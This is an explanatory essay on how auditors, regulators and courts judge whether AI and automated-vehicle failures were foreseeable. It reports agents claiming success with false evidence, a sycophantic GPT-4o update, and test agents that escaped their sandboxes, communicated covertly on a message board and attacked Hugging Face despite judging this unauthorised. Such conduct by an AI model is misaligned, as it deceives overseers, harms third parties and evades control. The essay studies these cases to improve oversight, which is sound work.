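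When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same task, the result reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that only some of the agents solved. A developer who had read only failed logs might have set a step limit and cut off runs that were about to succeed. This comparison has its own weakness, since the better agents may simply be more thorough. Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task would control for differences between both tasks and agents, but the data had only one run per agent on each task.

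*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to compare successful and failed runs step by step and find where they diverge. One pair of runs isn't enough, because any two runs will diverge somewhere.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Several methods try to locate the step where a failed run went wrong. They differ in whether they learn from failures, successes or both.

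*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses only failed runs. Its method, SOAP, relies on most steps being ordinary, even in a failed run. It uses a language model to turn each step into a list of numbers, finds patterns common to the whole collection, and gives a high error score to steps that fit selected patterns poorly. After a wrong click, an agent may spend many steps on confused attempts to recover, and those can look worse than the click itself. SOAP therefore raises the score of an earlier step if suspicious later steps depended on it.

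In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present OAT, a method that learns from 100 runs, all successful, how an agent's steps normally follow one another. It then looks for steps in a failed run that depart from the pattern. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) uses both successful and failed runs. It calculates how suspicious each action is from how often the action appears in each run and which runs succeeded. With both kinds of run, an action that appears in nine out of ten failures is much less suspicious if it also appears in nine out of ten successes.

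In a test by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, learning from failures worked better than learning from successes. Using the same small language model, SOAP, which learns from failures, picked the step that human annotators had marked in 23% to 62% of runs, depending on the collection. OAT, which learns from successes, did so in 10% to 57%. SOAP did better on all five collections, but it was still wrong more often than right on four of them, so its answer is useful for deciding where to start reading and shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

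The test used only failed runs in which annotators had marked a decisive error, so it doesn't show what either method would do with a run that failed through bad luck. SOAP always selects the step with the highest score, so it would flag a step even in that case. OAT can use a threshold set on successful runs. If 5% of normal steps exceed that threshold, an auditor can expect about two false alarms in an ordinary run of 40 steps, so two flagged steps in a failed run of the same length would be no more than normal.

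Zhao and colleagues also tested whether failures were visible as they happened. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of each run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run could no longer be saved. It flagged at most 8.7% of failures before that point. A better monitor might have caught more, so this doesn't show that the rest were unforeseeable.

### The case for auditing the worst outputs

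Reading the worst outputs is often the fastest way to find a serious fault. Suppose a fault occurs in one run in 1,000 and wipes a customer's data each time. An auditor who reads runs at random would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. It would appear near the top of a list of the worst losses.

Developers can identify and fix some faults from a single case. If an agent can delete a live database without confirmation, the developer can see that from the access rules and fix it without knowing how often such deletions happen. HarnessFix's repairs also show that diagnosing failed runs can lead to real improvements, if someone tests the repairs on other tasks.

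A list of the worst outputs can only include failures that somebody noticed. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with false evidence. The researchers could tell that those runs had failed because each task came with its own tests. A company that relied on its agents' reports would have counted them as successes, and would have found the failures only by checking work that looked good.

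## Can warnings and predictions made beforehand settle the matter?

If an engineer writes in March that an agent could delete live data, and the agent does so in April, hindsight can't have shaped the warning. A dated record like this is direct evidence of what someone foresaw, whereas reconstructions and blinded reviews can only suggest what a competent person would have foreseen.

Hindsight can still affect which records an auditor finds and how the auditor reads them. After a data loss, an auditor will search the company's email for "delete" and miss the many other dangers people mentioned. A vague remark may also seem more pointed than it was, as the line about British caution did in Fischhoff's experiment. Statistical predictions avoid some of these problems because they can cover every task, including the ones that went well.

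### Predicting failure from earlier results

An assessor model estimates the chance that another AI system will succeed at a task, before that system attempts it. To train one, researchers run the system on test items outside its training data. As *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes, each item becomes a row in a table, with a description of the task, a description of the system, the system's answer and the correct answer. The assessor learns from these rows to predict how well the system will do, using only the two descriptions. *Beyond the high score* (2025) notes that researchers can score these predictions with the Brier score, like other probability forecasts.

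*100 instances is all you need* (2024) cites earlier work in which a small assessor could screen out almost half of a much larger language model's failures before anyone ran the larger model. Such a filter is less useful if it also rejects many tasks that the larger model would have got right.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained assessors to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, based on the demands of the question. They had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, from 0 for no demand to a top level of "5+". A puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number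 records how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers trained one assessor for each of 15 language models, with these 19 numbers as its input.

They measured accuracy with the AUROC. To see what it means, pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. The AUROC is the share of such pairs in which the assessor gave the better chance to the question that the model got right. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect assessor scores 1. The table compares the assessor with a language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the question:

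| What the assessor had to predict | AUROC using task demands | Calibration error using task demands | AUROC using the question's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

These are averages weighted toward the more accurate models. On unseen benchmarks, most of the drop came from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. All 15 models are now old, and the leading systems of 2026 also reason before answering, so the lower figures may be a better guide to them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to test questions that covered too few combinations of demands and included too few very hard ones.

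Suppose an assessor trained before the failure gave a system a 70% chance of misreading a contract, and the system then misread it. If the assessor is well calibrated on similar contracts, the failure was likely. The developer could have known this if it had such an assessor or could have built one with reasonable effort. Once the researchers had the test results and ratings, training an assessor took four seconds per language model on an ordinary processor.

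A high predicted risk doesn't prove that the system could have done better, because the contract may have been too hard for any model. The avoidable mistake may have been giving it the contract without having anyone check the result.

A low predicted risk is harder to interpret. Suppose an assessor gives 2,000 tasks a 5% risk of failure and another 100 tasks a 60% risk, and both figures are right. The system fails at about 100 of the low-risk tasks and 60 of the high-risk ones, so most of its failures come from tasks that looked safe. Some of those 100 failures may still have been foreseeable from information the assessor didn't use, such as a customer's complaint about the same fault a week earlier. If the possible loss was large, a safeguard was needed even if the 5% estimate was correct.

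The auditor also has to check that the assessor's training data didn't include the failure itself or any later results.

### A vague warning about GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence it had before the release:

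| Source of evidence | Before the release |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Internal discussions | Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while |
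| Launch tests for sycophancy | There were none |

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users in a trial had liked it. A week later, the company said this was "the wrong call" and that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let testers' impressions block a launch even when user trials look good. It had already promised more user testing in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and now planned to let volunteers try some models early. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and the user trial over the testers.

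OpenAI and Willison both made these judgements after they knew how the update turned out. "Slightly off" could describe many harmless changes, and some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style. An auditor would want to see the testers' original notes, because OpenAI wrote its summary after the outcome.

A better argument against the launch doesn't depend on the outcome, so OpenAI could have worked it out before the release. A successful trial is evidence against a fault only if a model with that fault would be less likely to succeed. Many people enjoy being agreed with, so a sycophantic model could do as well in a user trial as a sound one. If 90% of sound updates and 90% of sycophantic ones would pass, then passing doesn't make sycophancy any less likely.

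The company had therefore discussed a risk but had no launch test for it, and relied on a trial that was poorly suited to finding it. It was also researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet made that work part of its launch process. Like Railway with its 48-hour window, OpenAI had part of a safeguard but hadn't applied it where it was needed.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

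In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated test environments and broke into outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. People inside OpenAI had seen or reported several signs of trouble before then:

- Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives. A New York Times report, which ran in The Straits Times and Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), says they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.
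- In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board. On-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation, as Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.
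- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team made repairs, and the cybersecurity tests resumed.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until about a week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The observation from late May is the strongest evidence because nobody has to interpret it as a prediction. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access in many of these environments, which means it had already decided that they shouldn't have it. The team then saw that the restriction had failed. This shows that a barrier against an attack on another company wasn't working, though not that anyone expected such an attack.

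Who could have foreseen the breach is a harder question. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Resuming the tests after repairs may have been reasonable given what they knew. But the organisation as a whole also had what its own team saw in May, and asking other teams about similar problems would have taken little effort. The on-call staff in June did know about the message board. An auditor could test their decision by mixing the alert with others from the same month and showing them all to reviewers who don't know what happened next.

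The employees' emails identified poor monitoring, a weakness that helped the attack go unnoticed. The executives' reported reply was about the schedule, so it doesn't show that they had looked into the concern and found it mistaken.

During the intrusion, one of the agents wrote in its reasoning that what they were doing was "arguably unauthorized", so it had enough information at the time to stop and ask.

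Some of OpenAI's later findings don't count as warnings. After the breach, the company used what it had learned to improve its monitor, then searched old training records and found that agents had increasingly probed their environments and contacted one another without permission. The agents did this before the breach, but the improved monitor didn't exist then. The finding counts against OpenAI only if its older tools could have detected the behaviour.

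Earlier test results are a borderline case. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the agents' test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Even a simple assessor could have predicted from the earlier results that the agents would fail at these tasks, but not that they would respond by attacking other companies' systems.

OpenAI writes in its technical report, quoted by Sabin, that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. OpenAI is conceding that an earlier response was possible, but not that a reasonable team would have made one. An auditor can't judge that without knowing how many other signals looked just as serious but turned out to be false alarms.

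### How many warnings came to nothing?

Large organisations receive many warnings, and an auditor who starts from a failure sees mainly the ones that came true. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but it doesn't say how often its testers had found earlier updates "slightly off".

The missing number matters a great deal. Suppose 5% of updates are bad and testers say that something feels off in 80% of those. If they also say so about 60% of good updates, the chance that an update with such a remark is bad is

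(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 7%

If they say so about only 10% of good updates, the chance is 30%. The same remark could be a routine complaint or a good reason to delay a launch, depending on how often they make it about good updates.

The auditor also needs to know what acting on the warnings would have required. Suppose a company receives 400 internal warnings in a year and has ten serious failures, eight of them after a warning. Only 2% of the warnings came before a failure, but an auditor who reads only the files on the failures will find that someone had warned the company in 80% of cases, which looks damning.

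Now suppose that investigating a warning costs $20,000, that a failure costs $500,000, and that an investigation always prevents the failure. The auditor sorts the warnings by whether they described a specific fault that someone had seen:

| Warnings | Number | Followed by a failure | Cost of investigating them all | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 40 | 6 (15%) | $0.8 million | $3 million |
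| Vague | 360 | 2 (0.6%) | $7.2 million | $1 million |
| All | 400 | 8 (2%) | $8 million | $4 million |

Under the negligence formula, an investigation is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 4% (20,000 / 500,000). Investigating every warning would cost twice as much as it saved, so the company can't be at fault just because it ignored a warning that came true. But ignoring a specific warning was a mistake, even in the 34 cases where no failure followed, because the chance of failure after a specific warning was 15%, well above the threshold.

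If each failure cost $5 million instead, an investigation would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeded 0.4%, and the company should have looked into even the vague warnings. This is one reason to expect more caution from a company testing agents that can attack other people's computers than from one testing a shopping assistant.

Whether a warning justifies acting also depends on what the action would cost. At a loss of $500,000, a 0.6% chance of failure justifies spending about $2,800, which might pay for a few days of a tester's time. Besides launching or cancelling in April 2025, OpenAI could have asked the testers what felt off and written a small test for it. That would have been reasonable even if most such remarks didn't point to a real problem.

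A warning can be right even if no failure follows, because someone may have acted on it and prevented the failure, or the fault may have happened to cause no harm that year. To avoid counting such warnings as false alarms, the auditor should check whether the fault existed as well as whether a failure followed, and should count separately any warnings that led someone to prevent a failure. Whoever sorts the warnings into specific and vague shouldn't know which ones came true.

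How an organisation treats warnings also affects how many it gets. If auditors hold every ignored warning against a company, its managers have a reason to discourage people from writing warnings down. A lack of written warnings is therefore weak evidence that nobody saw the danger. Employees who want to be proved right, on the other hand, have a reason to warn about everything.

### Pre-mortems and failure thresholds

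An organisation can seek out warnings by holding a pre-mortem before a launch. The team imagines that the project has already failed and writes down what went wrong. People easily think of causes once they know an outcome, and a pre-mortem uses that tendency while there is still time to act.

Each possible cause of failure that a team lists before a launch needs a probability and a sign to watch for. If the team simply lists fifty ways the launch could fail, an auditor will almost always find the real cause among them, and it will seem that the team knew. A team preparing a chatbot update might write that there is a 10% chance that training on users' ratings will teach the model to flatter people, and that the sign would be more agreement with false statements.

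The team should also decide in advance what result would stop the launch. Suppose the current model agrees with 20% of false statements, and the team will delay the update if the new model's rate is more than 5 percentage points higher. If each model answers 200 independent prompts, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 0.04

or 4 points. An update that changed nothing would then exceed the threshold about 11% of the time. With 1,000 prompts per model, it would do so only about 0.3% of the time, and the test would almost always catch a true rise of 10 points. The team can therefore work out its rate of false alarms before launch, which is rarely possible with a remark that something feels off.

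OpenAI's promise to let testers' impressions block a launch doesn't specify how many testers have to object, or how strongly. Without a threshold, an auditor who knows that an update failed can always say that the objections were strong enough. A rule that three objections out of ten testers will delay a launch would be crude, but people could later check whether the company followed it. In the 2026 incident, a rule could have required the test to stop after any unauthorised internet access by the agents until someone explained it. That rule is easy to write in hindsight, but the agents' internet access was already restricted before the incident.

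A company may still have good reason to override a warning or a threshold. Whoever makes that decision can record the reason and the estimated probability of failure, and keep the record whether or not the launch goes well. Suppose managers override testers on 20 launches and each time put the chance of having to withdraw the update at 5%. If their estimates are right, they should expect about one withdrawal, and the chance of four or more is less than 2%. An auditor who found four could conclude that the managers were underestimating the risk, but couldn't tell from this which of the four launches they should have stopped. A company that releases five major updates a year would need at least four years to collect 20 such cases.

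## How do regulators, courts and crash investigators decide that harm could have been avoided?

Regulators of automated cars try to decide before any crash which collisions a competent driver could avoid. The UN Economic Commission for Europe publishes their most exact standard in UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. One annex uses a simulated "competent and careful human driver" to sort dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated system should avoid it too.

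One such situation is a cut-in, where a slower car suddenly moves into the lane ahead. The annex has two driver models. The first works like this:

1. The driver notices nothing until the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane, because cars normally wander that far.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
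4. The driver brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a car in the next lane at 64 km/h, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The other car moves sideways at 1 metre per second, and the gap is 20 metres when it passes the 0.375-metre mark. The modelled driver uses up 11.50 metres of the gap while perceiving and reacting, 5.54 metres while the braking builds up, and 3.93 metres at full braking before the speeds match:

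11.50 + 5.54 + 3.93 ≈ 21.0 metres

The driver is a metre short and hits the other car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h, so the collision counts as unpreventable. If the perception time were 0.2 seconds instead of 0.4, the driver would need only 19 metres, and the collision would count as preventable.

The driver in the second model can start reacting as soon as the other car moves sideways, braking gently at first and harder as the danger grows. This driver avoids the collision if the other car started from the middle of its lane.

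The regulation also has a binding formula for cut-ins. It applies at the moment when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If the other car has been moving sideways in view for at least 0.72 seconds by then, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term is the time needed to brake at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay. In the example the limit is 1.18 seconds. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the other car is 1.8 metres wide, 1.23 seconds are left, so the system must avoid the collision.

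| Test | Verdict on the same cut-in |
|---|---|
| First driver model | Unpreventable |
| First driver model, perceiving the risk 0.2 seconds sooner | Preventable |
| Second driver model | Preventable |
| Binding formula | The system must avoid it |

### Are the modelled drivers competent and careful?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real cut-ins from recorded American driving in which the human driver had avoided a crash. They removed the human's braking from each recording and let a model drive instead.

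The first model braked in 34 of the events, later than the human in 27 of them, and crashed in three. Its reaction time stays the same no matter how fast the other car moves sideways, and all three crashes involved quick sideways movements. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events. In one event, it braked for a car two lanes away.

Every driver in the sample had avoided a crash, so no model could have avoided more crashes than they did. Including only successful drivers probably matters little, because only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The drivers were also younger than average and probably not unusually careful, which makes the first model's late braking harder to defend.

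Judging automated cars against a model that reacts too slowly excuses crashes that people would have avoided. An overcautious model sets too high a standard. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly, as cars do, and cuts in sharply a second or two later. The overcautious model may already be braking because of the drift and so avoid a crash that no careful person could have avoided.

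The regulation gives no source for the first model's values, although a Japanese industry document gives some background. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes a method meant to justify such choices better. It uses data to estimate which versions of a cut-in or sudden braking are reasonably foreseeable, and a driver model to determine which collisions are preventable. Someone still has to decide how rare a situation must be before a manufacturer can ignore it.

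### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars with NIEON, a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Few human drivers meet that standard all the time. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the model's response time depends on how quickly the conflict develops and is based on data from people who were watching the road. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening the response time, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of human drivers.

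In 2022, Waymo reported results from reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either its own software or a modelled driver. The modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% of the crashes and reduced the risk by 93%.

The modelled driver's failures are evidence that attention alone wouldn't have prevented those crashes. But Waymo built the model, chose its response time and ran the simulations of its own software. An outside auditor could repeat the comparison with several response times and report how many verdicts change.

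### British law and the new UN rules

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles but doesn't include a driver model. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is about total harm, so meeting it doesn't show that a particular crash was unavoidable.

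The UN's vehicle forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules require these systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver and the vehicles to record safety data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. But a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) describes the new regulation as a draft. It will count as adopted after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

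The forum also approved a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement, to which the United States is a party. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country must then start its own process to bring such a regulation into national law.

The new rules give manufacturers more freedom than Regulation 157 does. Meeting reports filed with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describe the new rules as relying less on strict pass marks and more on monitoring, audits of safety management and a "safety case" (a structured argument backed by evidence). The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, would have manufacturers explain how they define and apply the "competent and careful" standard. They could do this with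 a driver model or a description of good behaviour.

A manufacturer could then choose a lenient driver, but it would have to do so in writing before the crash, so that an auditor could later apply and criticise that standard.

### What crash investigators look for

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

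The recorded sensor data made this comparison with a reference agent possible. The missing provision for pedestrians is also good evidence of a foreseeable error, because people cross roads away from crosswalks every day and a reviewer could have found the gap before any crash.

Investigators look for every change that might prevent the next accident, including changes that nobody had reason to make before the first one. American law therefore keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, and the inspectors created by the UK's 2024 Act don't assign blame. An auditor who uses an accident report to judge fault has to check separately which of its recommendations people could have thought of before the accident.

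### Negligence and the knowledge of the time

In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. English judges stated the rule against hindsight clearly in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). A hospital had stored glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant. The disinfectant seeped in through invisible cracks, and the contaminated anaesthetic paralysed two patients in 1947. Doctors knew of the danger by the time of the appeal, but the patients still lost. Lord Denning wrote that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles".

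The rule is hard to follow, as the jurors in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment showed. The verdict also depends on the evidence the parties present. In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil caught fire and damaged a wharf and two ships. The wharf's owners lost their case in 1961 because, on the evidence, nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The ships' owners sued separately and won in 1966. On the evidence in their case, a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire, and there was no good reason to let the oil spill.

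Lawyers often attribute the difference to the wharf owners' own conduct. Their welders had been working above the oil, so if the fire was foreseeable, the owners had been careless too, which could have defeated their claim. After an AI failure, the developer and the company that deployed the system may both prefer to call it unforeseeable. An auditor should therefore look for evidence that neither party has a reason to volunteer.

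### Is an agent's unexpected conduct foreseeable?

Legal writers disagree about how well negligence law can deal with AI. Andrew Selbst argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that it fits badly when people use AI to help make decisions. People often buy such a tool because it finds patterns they can't see, so they may have no way to tell when it is wrong. If courts excuse every error the user couldn't foresee, many victims will get no compensation.

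Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), argue for objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone intended. The law would compare the system's conduct with reasonable conduct and hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

Much of the disagreement is about how specifically to describe the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. The judges accepted that nobody could have expected an explosion, but held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, which was enough for the boy to win.

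The same reasoning applies to the PocketOS incident. Hardly anyone could have predicted that the agent would find that particular token and use it to delete that database. It is much easier to predict that an agent with broad access might destroy data. But if the description is as general as "the AI might make a mistake", every failure is foreseeable.

The precaution can help an auditor decide how broadly to describe the harm, because the description should cover all the harms that the precaution prevents. Suppose an agent could destroy data in 200 different ways, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance per session, and any of them would cost $500,000. Under the negligence formula, preventing each one is worth only $2.50 per session. Together, they have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so preventing them all is worth $500 per session. If a $50 confirmation step stops all of them, the company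 should have added it, even though it couldn't have predicted which of the 200 would happen.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and covers software, including AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

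According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable in this way for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The directive also covers damaged property and data, but not data used for professional purposes, so it wouldn't have helped PocketOS.

A maker can still use foreseeability as a defence. It escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product reached the market or while the maker still controlled it. Because developers usually keep updating their models, they often can't rely on what was known at launch. The directive lets member states remove the defence in some circumstances.

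This test is stricter than negligence because it doesn't matter what the company knew or what its competitors usually did. In a 1997 case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that all accessible knowledge counts, including the most advanced. An adviser to the court thought it would be unfair, for example, to expect a European manufacturer to know of research published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal.

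An English judgment under the older rules suggests that the defence may be of little use for familiar AI errors. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first they had no test to show which bags did. The judge held that the defence protects makers only when the risk is unknown, so it did not apply even when nobody could identify the infected bags.

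Developers similarly know that language models invent facts but can't say which answer will be wrong. If courts in the EU follow the blood judgment, the defence won't cover such answers, though it might still cover a kind of failure that nobody had seen before. The patient would first have to show that the product was defective, and a court could decide that users don't expect a chatbot to be right every time.

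### Foreseeable misuse under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of normal use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" before anything goes wrong. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

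The definition uses the word it is meant to explain, so it doesn't tell a provider how likely a misuse must be to count. But it does help victims, since a provider can't ignore a risk just because the instructions forbid the use that causes it. For example, busy employers often let a screening tool reject applicants with no human check, so the provider should have considered that use.

The required risk assessment also leaves a dated record of what the provider had considered. However, Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 regulation delayed the duties for the main list of high-risk uses, including this assessment, until 2 December 2027.

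### Should foreseeability matter at all?

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, whether or not they could have foreseen it. Supporters argue that this avoids much of the problem of hindsight. Suppose each run of an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a deletion that costs $2 million, and a safeguard costs $500 per run. Under a negligence rule, leaving out the safeguard is reasonable, because the expected loss is only $200 per run. But after a deletion, a jury might put the chance at 1 in 2,000, which raises the expected loss to $1,000 and makes the company look negligent.

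A company that expects such verdicts will pay $500 for a safeguard that prevents an average loss of $200. Under strict liability, it would pay for the actual losses, averaging $200 per run, and could leave out the safeguard without fearing what a jury will think. Jeffrey Rachlinski pointed out in 1998 that hindsight bias already pushes negligence toward strict liability, because it leads juries to find some careful defendants at fault.

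Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for dangers nobody knows about yet. Under negligence, a company may gain from not looking if a court would later find that the danger was unknown.

The main objection is that makers would have to pay for accidents that were not their fault, which could keep useful products off the market. Suppose automated cars cause 60 deaths over a distance in which human drivers would cause 100. If human drivers are legally at fault for half of those 100, they and their insurers pay for 50 deaths, while the makers of the automated cars pay for all 60, even though their cars are safer. Applying the same rule to human drivers would remove this disadvantage, but it would change the law for everyone who drives.

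Very large harms are a problem for either rule, since a company can't pay out more than it has. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports strict liability for especially dangerous AI, and punitive damages where the harm was smaller but the system could easily have caused a catastrophe. Courts would then have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which brings back the question of what was foreseeable.

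That question arises to some extent even in ordinary product cases. In the United States, the Restatement's test for a defective design depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. A jury that has seen the injury can easily think of an alternative.

In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament is divided over bringing the rules back. One Green MEP argued that people never call a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house.

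### How patent law guards against hindsight

Patent courts face the same difficulty when they judge inventions. An invention doesn't qualify for a patent if it would have been obvious at the time, but many inventions look obvious once someone has explained them. Courts judge obviousness from the standpoint of an imaginary "person skilled in the art", who has ordinary ability in the field and knows everything relevant that was public before the patent application. This person is assumed to know more than the reasonable person in a negligence case, because it doesn't matter how hard a document would have been to find.

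The European Patent Office asks whether the skilled person *would* have arrived at the invention, not merely whether they *could* have. An auditor can ask the same about a missed test. Any developer could have tested whether an agent would misuse a stray token, but they could also have run thousands of others. The auditor needs a reason, visible at the time, why a competent developer would have chosen that test.

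American courts also consider whether, before the invention, people had needed a solution for years and other experts had tried and failed to find one. If so, the invention probably wasn't obvious. For the same reason, an AI fault that several competent teams looked for and missed was probably hard to foresee.

These safeguards are meant to counter a large hindsight bias. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Gregory Mandel gave mock jurors the facts behind an invention for teaching baseball players to pitch. Among those who didn't know the inventor's solution, 24% thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with 76% of those who had read it. Warning jurors about hindsight made little difference.

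Some of that gap may be reasonable. People who haven't seen the solution don't know whether it is simple or complicated, and a simple one is more likely to have been obvious. But a simple solution can still be hard to find, so probably not all of the gap is justified. An auditor who has just read a one-line fix for an agent's failure should therefore be cautious about calling the fix obvious.

### When an AI saw what the doctor missed

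Jurors may soon have to judge many cases by comparing a person's performance with an AI's. Radiologists, for example, increasingly read scans with the help of software. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. One was against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and the other was against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some of them also read the AI's error rates.

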